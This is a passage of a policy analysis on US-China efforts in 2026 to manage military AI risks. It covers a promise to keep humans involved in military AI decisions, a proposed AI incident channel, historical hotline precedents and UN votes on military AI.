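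Bessent added slightly to the dialogue's agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes still found no public information about who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger it or what should follow an alert. Published accounts of the leaders' meeting on 19 November do not appear to provide this information either.

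### What happened in Shenzhen

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

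Both navies have ships with guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The broader promise would forbid automatic firing unless "involved" includes the officer who switched the gun on. The narrower one would allow it, along with everything else short of a "major" operation, a term Bessent did not define. An officer trying to obey the agreement would not know which version applied.

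The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 28 November 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

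Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. Chinese officials have little reason to contradict him in public, since they endorse human control themselves. But China could later deny having promised anything about its armed forces, and there would be no document to disprove the denial. Since Lima, the two governments' stated concern has widened from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general, but the evidence that they agree is now a television interview, which is weaker than the two official texts from Lima.

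It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, and Bessent attended their meeting, so both governments may count that discussion as the promised exchange. Neither seems to have announced a separate session or published any results from one. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and Washington had not released its own by 20 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

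### Do hotlines work?

During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In 1963 their governments opened a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow. The agreement did not define which events required a message. In 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. He used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an American intervention. Governments would use an AI incident channel for much the same purpose, to keep one side from misreading the other's actions.

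In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres with permanent staff. These centres later handled more than 25,000 notifications under the New START arms treaty, most of them routine.

American officials have had less success with hotlines to China. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by phone for hours. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. North Korea also stopped answering South Korea's routine daily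 calls in April 2023.

These failures partly reflect different views of what a hotline is for. American officials tend to see it as a safety device that matters most when relations are at their worst. Chinese officials have more often treated contact as part of the whole relationship, to be withheld when they think the United States is behaving badly. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar difference over AI. Beijing saw the earlier dialogue as part of a broader effort to stabilise relations, much like the climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risks.

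Some Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to a seat belt for a reckless driver, because the lines might encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China. That worry is reasonable for deliberate patrols, but it applies less well to an AI agent that nobody meant to send. Calls may also go unanswered because Chinese officers have nothing to say until the leadership in Beijing has decided what happened.

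Even a call that gets through may not persuade anyone. If Chinese investigators have already found a stray American AI agent, Washington's explanation is weak evidence that it was an accident. A warning before the discovery is much stronger evidence, because a deliberate intruder normally wants to stay hidden. Suppose Beijing would otherwise think an accident and an attack equally likely, and Washington would give early warning of 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks. An early warning would then raise the probability of an accident from 50% to 92%.

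If no warning comes, however, the probability that the incident was an accident falls to 30% with those invented figures, because Beijing now expects a warning. A genuine accident that the company failed to notice would look more suspicious than it would have without a channel. A duty on companies to monitor their agents and report quickly therefore matters. If companies miss most accidents, early warnings will be rare and Beijing will learn little from silence. If the two governments wrongly believe that companies catch most accidents, the channel could make a misunderstanding worse.

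### Votes and signatures

Many governments have supported international rules for military AI, but the great powers have been less willing. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The same month, Russia and two other states voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that talks on autonomous weapons belong in an expert group in Geneva. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block any result.

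In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it. The United States had endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in Lima a year earlier, under President Biden, but a nuclear power can accept that principle with one rival and still not want the rest of the world to discuss its command systems.

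The summits on responsible military AI show a similar retreat. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the document from Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Support for declarations at the general AI summits has been less steady. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, including both the United States and China. This one was easier to sign because its commitments were voluntary and mostly general. Domino Theory reported that the United States and China also signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 text on emerging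 technologies, shortly before their September talks.

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military uses, and governments planned the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. This time Russia voted in favour, as did China, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. Russia evidently accepts some UN bodies on AI and resists most where its armed forces are concerned.

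Russia could have joined the Lima pledge on 19 November 2026, when Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum* listed nuclear risks, energy and international institutions among the declaration's subjects, and neither outlet reported a three-way commitment on AI in nuclear command.

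### Are these steps only symbolic?

The agreements so far have probably reduced the risk very little. None limits what a laboratory may train or what an army may buy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Bessent said afterwards that the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the incident channel. Regular talks can also achieve nothing. Before the Geneva talks, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that the dialogue could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

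Supporters reply that a channel has to exist before governments can improve it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, but he told a panel that the dialogue could still build confidence, according to VOA. These views are compatible with the sceptics' description of the record, and the two sides disagree about what regular contact will produce later.

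The best American-Chinese precedent for an AI dialogue is the two militaries' maritime safety consultations, which began in 1998 and have a mixed record. Godek and Elmgren draw on the consultations in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which proposes a standing AI dialogue. They find that such channels last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some value in attending. The maritime consultations did not prevent the Hainan collision. The two militaries did not agree on rules for encounters at sea and in the air until 2014, and China suspended the consultations in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

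But Chinese and American officers later resumed talks, meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 while the chip dispute continued. They reviewed how the two sides had applied those rules and agreed on an agenda for 2027 (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026)). So a channel between these two governments can become more substantive with use, although this one took sixteen years to do so and failed at a tense moment. AI is developing too fast for a similar timetable to be very reassuring.

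The two governments could make faster progress with incidents that are already public. American officials could give China a technical account of the attack on Hugging Face, and Chinese officials could describe a comparable case at one of their companies. Neither would have to reveal a secret, and each side's engineers would learn what information the other needs. The governments could also send routine test messages, as the operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have done since the 1960s, so that each knows before an emergency whether the other will answer.
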